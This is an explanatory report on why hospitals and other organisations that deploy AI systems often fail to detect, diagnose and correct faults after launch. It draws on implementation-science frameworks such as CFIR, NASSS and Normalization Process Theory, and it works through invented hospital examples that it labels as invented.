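# Why deploying organisations fail to oversee the AI systems they adopt

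## What does it take to oversee an AI system after adopting it?

Overseeing an AI system means watching how it behaves in use and stepping in when it goes wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using a system for a particular task. The paper adds that an organisation has to assign people to oversight, train them and give them a place in its structure. How well an organisation does this depends on its staff, data, contracts and habits as much as on the software. Most of what is known about this comes from hospitals.

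### Deployer and supplier

The deployer and the supplier share the work of overseeing an AI system. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own operations, whether it bought, licensed or built it. The supplier, called the "provider" in EU law, is the company that develops or sells the system. Under the AI Act, according to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a provider develops a system or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, while a deployer uses a system under its own authority. A hospital that writes its own prediction model and runs it on its own wards is therefore both provider and deployer.

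Neither the supplier nor the deployer of an AI system normally has all the information needed to oversee it. The supplier knows what data it trained the model on, how the model handles a blank field and what changed in the latest release. Usually only the supplier can retrain the model or rewrite its code. The deployer works with the patients, applicants or customers. It holds the live inputs, can find out what staff did with each output, and eventually learns how things turned out. It can change who receives an alert and whether the system runs at all, and often the threshold at which the alert fires.

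*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, drew on three workshops and 87 papers and found complaints from both developers and outsiders about missing information. Developers often do not know how customers use their models unless a deployer monitors the use and passes the information on. Outsiders can see little of the data and components inside the product. Privacy law and trade secrecy prevent the two sides from sharing some of the logs and documents that would fill these gaps.

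### The oversight loop

Overseeing an AI system in use means repeating five steps: detecting a problem, finding its cause, deciding what to do, correcting it, and checking that the correction worked. Gaube and colleagues describe a similar loop with four steps (monitor, assess risk, decide, intervene), in which the effects of each intervention give the overseers new information.

A hypothetical hospital buys a deterioration score, which estimates how likely a ward patient is to need intensive care soon. The score uses vital signs and laboratory results from the electronic health record (EHR), the hospital's software for keeping patient records and placing orders. One of its inputs is blood lactate, which tends to rise when tissues run short of oxygen. When the laboratory replaces its analysers, the lactate test gets a new code. The software still queries the old code, finds nothing, treats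 the test as not done and fills in a normal value. Patients whose lactate would have pushed them over the alert threshold now stay below it, and the screen looks the same as before.

Somebody has to detect this. A ward nurse may notice that two patients with low scores went to intensive care in one week, or an analyst may notice that the share of blank lactate fields jumped on a particular Tuesday. The nurse has the harder job, because these scores miss so many patients even when they work normally that a few more misses do not stand out. According to *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration*, the early warning scores in common use often catch fewer than a quarter of deterioration events.

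The hospital then has to find the cause. Low scores in sick patients could come from the new code, a change in the kind of patient the hospital admits, nurses charting vital signs late, or an update the supplier installed the night before. To tell these apart, the hospital needs someone who knows the laboratory's codes, someone who knows the interface between the laboratory system and the EHR, and a supplier document that explains how the model handles missing values. The supplier may not have written that document, and the two people the hospital needs may never have met.

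The decision is also difficult. If the hospital switches the score off, the wards lose the alerts that still work. If it leaves the score on, staff take false comfort from low numbers. It could also keep the score running with a warning and have nurses calculate a simpler score by hand. Somebody needs the authority to choose between these options while the evidence is still limited.

How long the correction takes depends on who controls the interface. An analyst might map the new code to the old one in an afternoon if the hospital controls it, but if the supplier does, the hospital has to file a ticket and wait for the supplier to make the change.

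The repair itself can go wrong. Suppose the new analysers report lactate in milligrams per decilitre, while the old ones used millimoles per litre. The figures are about nine times larger, and the repaired mapping doesn't convert them, so the score raises alarms for healthy patients. A check on the day of the repair would find this before ward staff do. The hospital should also review the weeks of the fault for patients the score missed.

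Several people share this work. In Gaube and colleagues' hospital example, an AI tool flags bleeding on head scans. A radiologist overrides a wrong output, a safety officer reviews the pattern across many scans, a governance committee restricts the tool to certain patients, and a clinical lead suspends it for the affected uses and reports to the vendor. Oversight can fail at any handover between them.

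### How systems go wrong after launch

Drift is a change in a system's performance over time because patients, data, equipment or practice have changed. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) sorts the causes of drift by which probability distribution changes, where X is the model's inputs and Y is the outcome it predicts. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes but the relation between inputs and outcome, P(Y|X), does not, as when a model built on elderly patients is used on younger ones. In label shift, the outcome becomes more or less common, so P(Y) changes, as in an outbreak. In concept shift, P(Y|X) changes, so the same inputs imply a different probability of the outcome, for instance after a new guideline redefines a diagnosis.

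When a clinical model drifts, its calibration (the match between predicted risks and actual frequencies) often worsens before its ranking of patients does. In a well-calibrated model, about 80% of patients with a predicted risk of 0.8 have the event. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four clinical AI systems in one large health care organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody altered the models. All four had met their acceptance criteria before launch but got worse afterwards. The AUROC of one system, which predicted deterioration, fell from 0.82 before launch to 0.81 in the first six months and 0.78 after that. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a patient who will deteriorate above one who will not, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The system's calibration slope, which should be 1, fell from 1.01 to 0.88 to 0.71 over the same periods.

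The decline in that model's calibration was most strongly correlated with missing inputs (a standardised coefficient of −0.42) and hardly at all with patients' demographics (−0.05). These correlations come from a single organisation and cannot establish what causes drift in general, but they fit the idea that a hospital's routines change faster than its patient population.

A silent failure, like the lactate code, produces no error message. Similar failures have occurred in practice without AI. *Assessment of Health Information Technology–Related Outpatient Diagnostic Delays*, a study of US veterans' health care, lists inactivated radiology codes that failed to trigger notifications, a laboratory test that didn't flag an abnormal result because it had no cut-off for "abnormal", and a printer that failed to print more than 1,000 letters with test results.

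*Where Does Responsibility Lie?* quotes a 2016 analysis by Wright and others of clinical decision support systems (CDSS), the software that gives clinicians alerts, reminders or recommendations. They judged malfunctions widespread and the existing testing, monitoring and feedback "inadequate to detect CDSS malfunctions before they reach users". The causes are often routine changes. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists changes in clinical recommendations, workflows, software releases and hospital policy. For machine learning on laboratory data, *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* adds new reagent lots, new analysers and changed coding practices. The people who make such changes may not know that a model depends on what they are changing.

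A system can also work as designed and still do harm if people use it for something else. The AI Act defines a system's "intended purpose" by what the supplier specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The European Commission page uses "reasonably foreseeable misuse" for departures from that purpose that ordinary human behaviour makes likely. Suppose bed managers in the invented hospital start using the deterioration score to choose which patients can leave intensive care. The score still works as designed, but the supplier tested it on ward patients and may never hear of the new use.

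Some users ignore the system. *Reducing Alert Fatigue by Sharing Low-Level Alerts With Patients* defines alert fatigue as occurring when alerts take so much time and mental energy that clinicians override relevant alerts along with irrelevant ones. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety* notes that hospitals sometimes abandon technically sound tools after deployment, often because the tools fit poorly into daily work.

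Other users defer to the system. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) describes "calibration debt", in which each satisfactory use makes people rely on a system a little more, while severe failures may be too rare to correct them. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026), a review of 18 studies, includes one on brain scans in which AI help improved diagnostic performance but also led readers to change some decisions wrongly. Ignoring a system and deferring to it both make its failures harder to detect. If a score stops flagging patients, a nurse who ignores it will not notice, and one who trusts it will find the low numbers reassuring.

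Testing before launch can catch some problems, but it catches none of these reliably. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicts obstructive hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney behind a blockage, in infants. When the developers ran it on live patients without showing clinicians its predictions, its AUC (the same measure as AUROC) fell from 0.90 to 0.50, no better than chance. They traced the fall to differences in the infants' ages, in which kidney had the blockage and in the image format. After correcting for these, they got 0.85 to 0.91 on two further silent datasets. This is a strong argument for local evaluation, testing a system on the deployer's own data instead of relying on the supplier's results.

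A trial tests a system only during the months in which it runs. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* notes that a model that works in one period or hospital may fail in another. For example, a test in January cannot include a laboratory code introduced in March. Testers also test only the intended purpose, so they learn nothing about the uses that staff will invent. In a silent trial, clinicians never see the output, so the trial cannot show whether they would ignore it or rely on it. Generative systems are harder still to test because, as Rao and colleagues stress, the same input can produce different outputs on different runs. A single passed test is therefore weaker evidence than it would be for ordinary software.

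### Not looking, not seeing, not acting

A hospital may fail to correct a bad score and keep using it for any of three quite different reasons, but the failure looks much the same to an outsider in each case.

The hospital may not check the score once the project team that installed it has moved on, because doing so is in nobody's job description. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops thought that some organisations choose to avoid monitoring because of the expense.

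An organisation can monitor a model and still misjudge how well it is working. After six months, the AUROC of Kopanitsa's deterioration model was 0.81, against an original 0.82, but its calibration had already worsened, so an analyst who checked only the AUROC would have missed the problem. El Arab and colleagues found the same problem in a study where clinically meaningful drift barely changed the aggregate figures. A good model can also appear to be getting worse when staff act on its warnings and prevent the events it predicted. Gaube and colleagues break successful monitoring into having the right information, noticing it and interpreting it correctly, and a hospital with a good dashboard can still fail at any of these.

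Alternatively, people in the hospital see the fault and nothing happens. The nurse reported the low scores in April, the informatics team confirmed the cause in May, and the supplier's fix is due in the August release. One participant in Rao and colleagues' workshops asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" Gaube and colleagues say that intervening takes authority, skill, willingness, an understanding of the situation and coordination with others, and that an intervention must also be available. Kasneci and Kasneci warn that when reviewers "lack time, evidence, or authority", human review can survive in name only.

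Hospitals already make this distinction in bedside care. Their rapid response systems have one arm that detects patients at risk and another, a team of clinicians, that treats them. With software, detection and response are easily confused. More measurement may help a hospital that never looked for faults, but it does very little for one whose nurses reported the fault weeks ago. If a survey covers only whether a hospital monitors its AI, it will identify a failure to look but miss the other two failures.

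### What implementation science studies

Implementation science, the study of why innovations succeed or fail in practice, can address why one organisation follows through on oversight and another does not. Researchers in this field start with a treatment, tool or routine that works, or should, and study why one hospital adopts and keeps it while another drops it within a year. They look at staffing, leadership, money, the fit with existing work and the difficulty of the innovation itself, and they have gathered such factors into general frameworks.

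Oversight is also an innovation in this sense. A hospital that buys a deterioration score has to adopt both the score and a new routine for checking it, and it can fail to adopt the routine even if it adopts the score successfully.

Health care probably has the longest record of evidence on what oversight requires. Hospitals had computerised alerts and records well before they could buy machine learning systems. They already count deaths and transfers, so failures tend to show up in their data. They also often investigate errors and publish the results. The US veterans' health system, for example, examines diagnostic delays through root cause analysis, which works back from an error to the conditions that allowed it.

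However, the record for AI is short compared with that for health IT. El Arab and colleagues screened 628 papers on clinical AI after development and kept 18, only a few of which observed systems in live use. Most of the 18 came from rich countries, and radiology was overrepresented. They also cite a 2024 review in which Khan and others judged implementation science for clinical AI still immature in practice. Working out which organisations can oversee their AI therefore means extrapolating partly from older software to newer, and then from hospitals to other organisations. The second step needs care because a hospital learns within days whether a patient with a low score ended up in intensive care, while an employer that screens applicants with a model rarely learns how the people it rejected would have done in the job. The employer would find a fault in the model much harder to see, even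 if it looked.

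## What do implementation frameworks predict about oversight?

Implementation researchers have written many frameworks. *Beyond Adoption* (Greenhalgh, Wherton and colleagues, 2017) found 28 for technology in health and social care alone, and added another. Six frameworks, five from implementation research and one from the study of business innovation, suggest which deployers will manage to oversee an AI system. None is about AI. Most grew out of health care, so they fit a hospital using a patient deterioration score better than an employer using a tool to screen job applicants.

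### The tool and its setting

The Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research (CFIR) is a list of factors that help or hinder an innovation. Damschroder, Aron and colleagues compiled it in *Fostering implementation of health services research findings into practice* (2009) because earlier theories overlapped and used different names for the same thing. They started from a review of nearly 500 publications, added 18 other theories, and sorted the factors into five domains. The intervention domain covers the innovation, including how complex it is and whether an organisation can try it on a small scale and undo it. The outer setting includes regulation, patients' needs and pressure from competitors. The inner setting includes the organisation's structure, communications, culture and resources. The individuals domain covers what people know and how confident they are. The process domain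 covers planning, engaging people, carrying out the plan, and reflecting and evaluating.

CFIR's developers later revised the framework after reviewing 376 articles and surveying researchers who had used it. *The updated Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research based on user feedback* (Damschroder, Reardon and colleagues, 2022) lists 48 constructs (separately defined factors) and 19 subconstructs. These include the technology for storing and analysing data, a culture that values learning, and "opportunity", meaning that a person has the time, scope and power to do their job.

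CFIR's developers think that each factor in the framework influences whether implementation succeeds, but they do not specify how the factors interact. An investigator can learn from CFIR that staffing and leadership both matter, but not whether a good leader can make up for missing staff. For the oversight loop, CFIR therefore lists components, such as people, data, communication and authority, without explaining how they work together.

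Greenhalgh and colleagues thought such lists of barriers did not adequately explain failure, because a project's success depends on how the factors interact. Their NASSS framework is named for nonadoption, abandonment, and the challenges of scale-up, spread and sustainability. They built it from a literature review and case studies of six UK technology programmes, including video consultations, pendant alarms and remote monitoring for heart failure. They followed the programmes for up to three years in more than 20 organisations, gathering over 400 hours of observation, 165 interviews and 200 documents. They then tried a near-final version of the framework on ten more programmes.

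NASSS has seven domains. Within each, a project can be simple (predictable, with few parts), complicated (with many interacting parts) or complex (dynamic, unpredictable and hard to break into parts).

| Domain | Simple | Complicated | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | Well understood and predictable | Not fully understood or predictable | Poorly understood, unpredictable or high-risk |
| Technology | Freestanding, dependable, easy to replace | Needs customising and training; hard to replace | Embedded in complex technical systems; highly vulnerable if the supplier withdraws |
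| Value | Clear business case; safe, effective and affordable | Weak business case; benefit unknown or contested | Implausible business case; possibly unsafe, ineffective or unaffordable |
| Adopters (staff, patients, carers) | No change in roles; nothing asked of patients | New skills or new staff; routine tasks for patients | Threat to jobs or professional identity; difficult tasks for patients |
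| Organisation | Well led, with spare resources; no new routines | Limited spare resources; new routines fit old ones | Severe shortages, such as frozen posts; new routines conflict with old ones |
| Wider context | Rules and funding in place; professional bodies supportive | Rules and funding under negotiation; professional bodies undecided | Legal or financial obstacles; professional bodies unsupportive or opposed |
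| Adaptation over time | Plenty of room to adapt; staff reflect and adjust as they go | Limited room to adapt; reflection has low priority | Serious barriers to adapting; a rigid plan discourages reflection |

Greenhalgh and colleagues attribute programme failure mainly to complexity in several domains at once. Complicated programmes were difficult but possible to implement, whereas programmes with complexity in many domains "rarely, if ever, became mainstreamed". Managers often made things worse by treating a complex problem as a complicated one that enough planning would solve.

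A deterioration score is complex in at least two NASSS domains, even leaving aside the hospital that buys it. Deterioration is high-risk and hard to predict, and the software depends on the EHR, the laboratory system and the interface between them. NASSS was designed around technologies that patients use themselves, so applying it to a score for ward staff goes slightly beyond its original purpose. Other studies have extended it in similar ways. For example, *Factors that influence the implementation of AI-driven lifestyle monitoring in long-term care* uses it to study AI that monitors older people.

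The domain most relevant to the oversight loop is adaptation over time. One of its two questions is about resilience, which includes the ability to detect critical events and respond to them in a coordinated way. Greenhalgh and colleagues cite research finding that new health IT reduced resilience because it left staff less time to talk, hid trends in the data and made routines brittle. If that holds for AI, a new score could make a hospital less able to notice the score's faults.

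### What people do and what they believe

Normalization Process Theory explains how a new practice becomes routine. May and Finch (2009), in *Implementing, Embedding, and Integrating Practices*, argue that this happens because people work at the practice, and that it lasts only while they keep doing so. They divide this work into four kinds and illustrate them with a British teledermatology service, in which specialists diagnosed skin disease from digital images instead of seeing patients in person.

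Coherence is the work of making sense of a practice. The dermatologists agreed on what remote diagnosis was, but when they used it they found that they missed what they used to learn from meeting patients. Cognitive participation is the work of getting people involved. Consultants could negotiate over joining the service, but nurses often could not. Collective action is the work of carrying out the practice and fitting it in with everything else. The service added to the specialists' workload. Reflexive monitoring is the work of judging whether the practice is worthwhile. People do this alone and in groups, through formal reviews and passing remarks, and they may change the practice as a result.

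May and Finch begin with the question "what is the work?", which is a good question to ask about a monitoring plan. A hospital can write a policy requiring monthly checks of its deterioration score, but somebody has to understand what the checks are for, persuade the laboratory to take part, find a morning each month to do them and decide whether they are worth the trouble. May and Finch's theory predicts that checks stop when people no longer do that work, even if the policy remains in force.

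Whether people take on such work depends partly on what they believe about it. Weiner (2009), in *A theory of organizational readiness for change*, defines readiness as a shared state of mind with two components. Change commitment is members' shared resolve to carry out a change, which depends on how much they value the change. Change efficacy is their shared belief that together they can do it. They judge this from the task's demands, their resources, and whether the timing and internal politics are favourable. Weiner argues that readiness leads members to start sooner, try harder, cooperate more and persist through setbacks, so they implement the change more effectively.

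Readiness in this sense is specific to one change. In Weiner's example, an organisation is ready for electronic medical records but not for a new scheduling system. Similarly, a hospital may be eager to adopt a deterioration score but have no interest in checking it. Weiner also distinguishes people who commit to a change because they want to from those who have to or feel they ought to, and argues that those who want to are the most committed. This suggests that a hospital that monitors its AI only because a regulator requires it will do the minimum.

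An organisation's readiness at launch may not last. *Managers' perceptions of organizational readiness for change within disability healthcare*, a Swedish study, describes readiness as something that can shift as circumstances change, and suggests adding time as a factor in Weiner's theory. This matters for oversight because the checks have to continue for as long as the tool is in use, even after the initial enthusiasm has faded.

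### Change and learning after launch

*The dynamic sustainability framework* (Chambers, Glasgow and Stange, 2013) deals directly with this later period. It argues against the idea that researchers can perfect an intervention before anyone uses it. It also rejects the common assumptions that benefits inevitably shrink as an intervention moves from trials to ordinary practice ("voltage drop") and that they shrink whenever staff depart from the protocol ("program drift"). Program drift is about what staff do and is unrelated to drift in an AI system.

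The framework has three levels: the intervention, the setting that uses it, and the wider system of regulation, markets and population. All three keep changing. Chambers and colleagues claim that an intervention survives and does good to the extent that it fits its setting and the setting fits the wider system, so an organisation has to keep measuring the fit and adjusting. They spell this out in seven tenets, which they want others to test:

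- Nobody should treat an intervention as finished before it is in use.
- An intervention can go on improving in practice.
- Feedback should use practical measures that matter to patients and staff.
- Voltage drop is avoidable.
- A good fit makes an intervention likelier to last.
- The organisation should value learning.
- The people affected should stay involved throughout.

Of the six frameworks, Chambers and colleagues' comes closest to post-deployment monitoring. They recommend continuous tracking, planning for staff turnover, and better information for deciding when to stop an intervention that does no good. However, they assume that the people who use an intervention can change it. A clinic can alter a course of psychotherapy, one of their examples, but a hospital that licenses a score for predicting patient deterioration usually cannot retrain the model.

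A hospital also has to understand what it measures before it can use it. Absorptive capacity is an organisation's ability to recognise useful knowledge from outside, take it in and apply it. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal introduced the idea in a 1990 paper on corporate research and development. They argued that this ability depends mostly on what the organisation already knows about related subjects. Earlier learning therefore makes later learning easier, and a company that stops investing in a fast-moving field may later fail to recognise the knowledge it is missing. In implementation science, Damschroder and colleagues included absorptive capacity in the original CFIR, and Greenhalgh and colleagues count it among the traits that make an organisation good at innovating.

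In the oversight loop, absorptive capacity matters most when a hospital has to find the cause of a problem. If a supplier's release note mentions a change in how the model fills in missing values, an analyst who has run a model before will see why this matters for lactate, while someone who hasn't may file the note without acting on it.

### Using a tool well and correcting it

Most of these frameworks explain adoption and continued use. Weiner measures success by consistent, skilful use of an innovation, while May and Finch ask whether a practice becomes routine. If nurses on every ward consulted a deterioration score on every shift, their hospital could do very well by either standard even while the score was missing every lactate result. Weiner accepts this limit, and notes that a badly designed change will not produce benefits however well people use it.

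Adoption research can also count good oversight as failure. If a hospital finds that its score is unsafe and permanently switches it off, a study of adoption would record an abandoned innovation, even though oversight may have worked. Researchers who use these frameworks to study oversight therefore need to know why a hospital stopped using a tool as well as whether it did.

Three constructs resemble the ability to correct. One of them, reflexive monitoring, covers users' judgements and the changes they make in response. But users can only judge what they can see, and a nurse has very little evidence of a silent failure.

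CFIR's "reflecting and evaluating" usefully separates whether the implementation is going well from whether the innovation itself is working. But it belongs to the process domain, which Damschroder and colleagues reserve for activities that end once implementation is complete. It would therefore not cover a change that the laboratory might make to its lactate code a year later.

NASSS's domain of adaptation over time has no such end date, and its question about resilience covers both detecting a problem and responding to it. The domain offers less guidance on the steps between detection and response, such as working out whether a low score comes from a new code or from late charting, and on later steps, such as confirming that a repair worked.

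The frameworks are more useful when the innovation under study is the checking routine instead of the AI system. Damschroder and colleagues ask CFIR's users to define "the thing" that continues when implementation is over. If the thing is a monthly review of the deterioration score, an investigator can ask the ordinary adoption questions the frameworks were made to answer: how complicated the review is, whether it fits into the analysts' week, who has time for it and whether anyone values it.

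### Six predictions

The six predictions below are this report's own inferences from the frameworks. Greenhalgh and colleagues doubt that anyone can firmly predict which factors will be decisive in a given case, and May and Finch hope at most for probabilistic forecasts. The predictions therefore cover only what makes oversight more likely.

1. Spare staff and usable data make oversight likelier. NASSS includes "slack", meaning spare resources that an organisation can put into new projects, and CFIR includes available resources, staffing levels and data systems. In Weiner's theory, people who see that resources are lacking lose confidence that they can do the job. Several organisations that Greenhalgh and colleagues studied did not seem to realise that a technology needs a budget beyond its purchase price. Spare staff and data should help most with detecting problems and checking repairs,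 the two steps that consist largely of looking at records. A hospital needs both, since an analyst cannot check outcomes that nobody recorded, and a dashboard is no use if everyone is too busy to open it.

2. An organisation that has run models before is likelier to oversee the next one. This follows from absorptive capacity and also from Weiner's theory, in which people judge their collective abilities more accurately when they have direct experience. A hospital that has already watched a model deteriorate knows roughly how much work monitoring takes. It should also find causes faster, because its staff know which questions to ask the laboratory and the supplier.

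3. Oversight is likelier where a named person owns the system and has the power to stop it. CFIR contributes the role of implementation lead, the idea that people need enough power to fulfil their roles, and "trialability", which in the 2009 version includes being able to reverse course. None of the frameworks has a construct for the authority to switch a system off, so this prediction goes furthest beyond its sources. Its main support is the decision step of the oversight loop, where a committee that meets every other month will act late.

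4. Simpler systems are easier to oversee. Greenhalgh and colleagues found that complexity in many domains prevented technologies from becoming routine, and the same should be true of the routine for checking them. The original CFIR suggests measuring complexity by the number of steps in a process and the number of choices at each decision point, as well as by how many departments take part. Each connection between a score and another system is one more place for a fault to start and one more team to consult about it. There is a plausible objection, which is that complex systems worry people and so attract more scrutiny, while nobody thinks to check a simple one. If so, complexity would make monitoring likelier but successful correction less likely.

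5. Oversight is likelier where front-line staff have a working channel for reporting problems. CFIR includes the quality of communications and a learning culture in which people feel safe to speak. May and Finch distinguish individual appraisal from communal appraisal, and a reporting channel is what turns one into the other. A nurse who privately distrusts the score has made an individual appraisal, but the hospital learns nothing from it until she tells someone who collects such reports. The channel "works" only if somebody at the other end reads the reports and replies. Otherwise staff have little reason to keep sending them.

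6. The less an organisation depends on its supplier, the likelier it is to correct faults. NASSS asks how vulnerable a project is to the supplier's withdrawal and how much room there is to adapt the technology. The original CFIR distinguishes an innovation's core from its "adaptable periphery", the parts that a site can change safely. With a licensed deterioration score, the supplier controls the core and the hospital can change only the periphery. Dependence may help with detection, though. A supplier with 200 customers could notice a fault at one hospital and warn the others, including small hospitals that would never have found it.

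These predictions will be hard to test separately. A large teaching hospital is likely to have more analysts, better data and more experience of running models than a small rural one, so a survey that finds better monitoring in teaching hospitals would support both predictions 1 and 2 without showing which factor matters. Experience may also increase or reduce dependence, because a hospital that learns to run models might start to build its own or might sign up for more than it can monitor.

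### Commitment against scrutiny

Although enthusiasm and leadership support appear throughout implementation science, none of the six predictions concerns commitment, because commitment to a tool could make oversight either better or worse.

In Weiner's theory, committed organisations persist through setbacks. This helps if the tool is sound and staff are still learning to use it. But when a deterioration score misses two patients in a week, the hospital must decide whether this is a setback to overcome or evidence of a fault. People who have resolved to make the score succeed have a reason to see it as a setback, and they may respond with more training when they should be looking at the data.

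The same is true of champions, the people who push an innovation through despite indifference or resistance. According to Damschroder and colleagues, champions believe in the innovation strongly enough to risk their reputation on it. A doctor who has staked her reputation on a score is poorly placed to announce that it doesn't work. The 2022 version of CFIR merges champions and formally appointed leaders into one role because users could not tell them apart. That was sensible for research on adoption, but it makes this conflict harder to see. For research on oversight, it matters a great deal whether the person who can stop a system also campaigned for it.

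A related difficulty arises in Normalization Process Theory, where May and Finch regard a shift from explicit to tacit appraisal as an important sign that a practice has become routine. People stop formally evaluating the practice and rely on their sense that it works. In the teledermatology service, the opposite happened. The doctors grew less confident in the images and demanded more evidence before making a diagnosis, and the service never became properly integrated into their work. This was a disappointing result for adoption, but it could be an example of oversight, in which doctors noticed that a tool gave them too little information and adjusted their practice accordingly.

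Chambers and colleagues disagree with this view of success. They want explicit measurement to continue for as long as an intervention is in use. The two views are compatible only if staff use the tool without thinking much about it while somebody else keeps measuring it. Neither framework sets out this division of labour.

Commitment to a tool probably also helps oversight. People who do not care about a tool are unlikely to spend time tracing its faults. Weiner cites research by Herscovitch and Meyer in which employees who wanted a change were more cooperative, for example by volunteering for problem-solving teams. Hospital staff who are sceptical of a deterioration score might ignore it altogether, and then nobody would notice when it failed.

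The effect of commitment on oversight may depend on what staff are committed to. Those who want to catch deteriorating patients have good reason to look for faults in the score, but commitment to the score itself is a reason not to. In Weiner's theory, readiness is specific to a particular change, so a researcher could measure commitment to using the tool separately from commitment to checking it. The frameworks give no grounds for assuming that the two rise together.

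### Two hospitals with the same score

Two invented hospitals, Northgate and Millbrook, buy the same deterioration score. Northgate is a large teaching hospital that has four data analysts and has run two models before. The supplier hosts the software and controls its connection to the laboratory system. The score runs on all 30 wards, nurses report problems to the general IT help desk, and only a committee that meets every two months can suspend it. The committee's chair persuaded the hospital to buy the score.

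Millbrook is a district hospital with one part-time analyst and no experience of running models. It uses the score on two wards and maintains the laboratory connection itself. The deputy medical director did not choose the score, but she is responsible for it and can suspend it with a phone call. She meets the ward nurses every Friday.

Northgate does better on predictions 1 and 2, and Millbrook on the other four. Then both laboratories change the code for lactate, and the software starts to fill in normal values.

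Within three days, Northgate's analysts notice that the share of missing lactate results has jumped. They find the cause by the end of the week and send the supplier a ticket. The committee next meets in five weeks, and its chair points out that the score still catches many patients. Nobody suspends the score, so nurses keep reading low values that the analysts know are wrong. The analysts test the supplier's repair the day it arrives.

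At Millbrook, nobody notices anything for six weeks. Then two nurses mention at the Friday meeting that patients with low scores have gone to intensive care, and the deputy medical director suspends the score that afternoon. The analyst wrongly suspects late charting and spends a month investigating it. Once he finds the new code, he corrects the mapping in an hour, but nobody checks whether the new analysers report lactate in the same units.

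The steps of the loop depend on one another, and a hospital corrects a fault fully only if it completes all of them. Counting predictions, which would put Millbrook ahead by four to two, is therefore not enough to compare the hospitals. If the steps were independent, the chance of completing the loop would be the product of the chances of completing each step. The hospitals and the figures below are invented.

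| Step | Northgate | Millbrook |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Find its cause | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Decide what to do | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Correct it | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Check the correction | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Complete the loop | 0.18 | 0.06 |

On these figures, another analyst would do little for Northgate. Even perfect detection would raise its chance of completing the loop only from 0.18 to 0.20. Giving one person the power to suspend the score would raise the chance of a timely decision to 0.9 and the chance of completing the loop to 0.33. An experienced analyst would help Millbrook more. If the analyst doubled its chances both of finding the cause and of checking the repair, its chance of completing the loop would rise from 0.06 to 0.26.

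The product is a crude measure because it does not count a partly complete loop. Millbrook's patients were safer once the deputy medical director suspended the score, even though the hospital did not yet know what was wrong with it. Northgate knew exactly what was wrong within a week but left the score running.

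## How far can these predictions be trusted?

The six predictions rest on frameworks that researchers have mostly used to explain results they already knew. A framework can do this well without being able to forecast. Researchers have rarely tested CFIR, NASSS or organisational readiness by writing down in advance what each implies for a set of organisations and comparing that with what happens. The evidence they do have concerns whether organisations put an innovation into use, not whether they catch its faults.

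### NASSS, mostly in retrospect

Shin, Hamovitch and colleagues (2025), in *The NASSS (Non-Adoption, Abandonment, Scale-Up, Spread and Sustainability) framework use over time*, collected the studies that had applied NASSS by December 2022. Of the 57 they found, 15 used the framework before implementation, 8 during, 33 after and one at several points. They suggest that more studies used it after implementation than before because the framework was new and many projects had begun before anyone could plan with it.

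The 15 early uses of NASSS cannot all be counted as tests of its predictions, because Shin and colleagues classed a study as prospective if it used NASSS to inform a design, whether or not anyone later checked a forecast. In one Swedish example they describe, Gremyr and others rated the complexity of a planned dashboard for schizophrenia care and concluded that the project needed a clearer account of its costs, benefits and risks. The advice is sensible, but if a team acts on such a warning and the project then succeeds, nobody can tell whether the warning was mistaken or the remedy worked.

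Of the 57 studies, 46 reported barriers in the adopter domain (staff, patients and carers) and 41 reported enablers there. NASSS evidently helps researchers decide where to look, but a domain that accounts for success about as often as failure is not much use for predicting which will occur. Researchers often left out adaptation over time, the domain closest to the oversight loop, or covered it under other headings.

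### CFIR, two sites against two

Early users of CFIR seldom tested it either. *A systematic review of the use of the Consolidated Framework* covered 26 articles, 15 of which investigated no outcomes. Six looked for associations between CFIR's constructs and outcomes. Only one built a predictive model, and it used the constructs as control variables.

The best-known direct test is *Evaluation of a large-scale weight management program* (Damschroder and Lowery, 2013). The US veterans' health system had sent a weight programme called MOVE! to 155 medical centres, with very uneven results. Damschroder and Lowery chose five centres, interviewed 24 staff by telephone and rated CFIR's constructs at each site from −2 (a clear hindrance) to +2 (a clear help). They then compared two sites where implementation had gone well with two where it had gone badly; the fifth was recovering from a failed start.

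Of 31 constructs, ten strongly separated the two successful sites from the two unsuccessful ones, and two did so weakly. Four sites can easily fall into the right order by chance. There are six ways to choose which two score highest, so a construct with random ratings and no ties has a one in six chance of putting the two successful sites on top. Across 31 constructs, chance alone would produce about five such results. Twelve is more than that, but the constructs were not independent, because the analysts often coded the same remarks under leadership, priority and resources.

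The analysts also knew, at least sometimes, which sites had succeeded. Damschroder and Lowery acknowledge that this could have biased the ratings. It could have affected the ratings for planning, for example. None of the sites had a formal planning process, but the analysts gave the successful ones a weak positive rating relative to the unsuccessful ones, and planning then counted among the ten constructs that strongly separated the two groups.

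With those cautions, the study provides a rough check on the six predictions. The predictions match its constructs only loosely, and the outcome it measured was a working weight programme.

| Prediction | Nearest evidence in the MOVE! study | Did it separate the sites? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Spare staff and usable data | Available resources; goals and feedback | Weakly; strongly |
| 2. Earlier experience | The site with the most developed earlier programme was a successful one | Not rated |
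| 3. Named owner with power to stop | Formally appointed leaders | No; four of five sites had a strong one |
| 4. Low complexity | Complexity | No; nearly every site found MOVE! complex |
| 5. Channel for front-line reports | Communications; learning climate | Strongly; strongly |
| 6. Low dependence on the supplier | Adaptability | No; four of five sites could adapt MOVE! freely |

A "no" in this table is weak evidence against a prediction. For example, if almost every site has a capable coordinator, having one cannot explain why some sites did better, but a site without one might still struggle.

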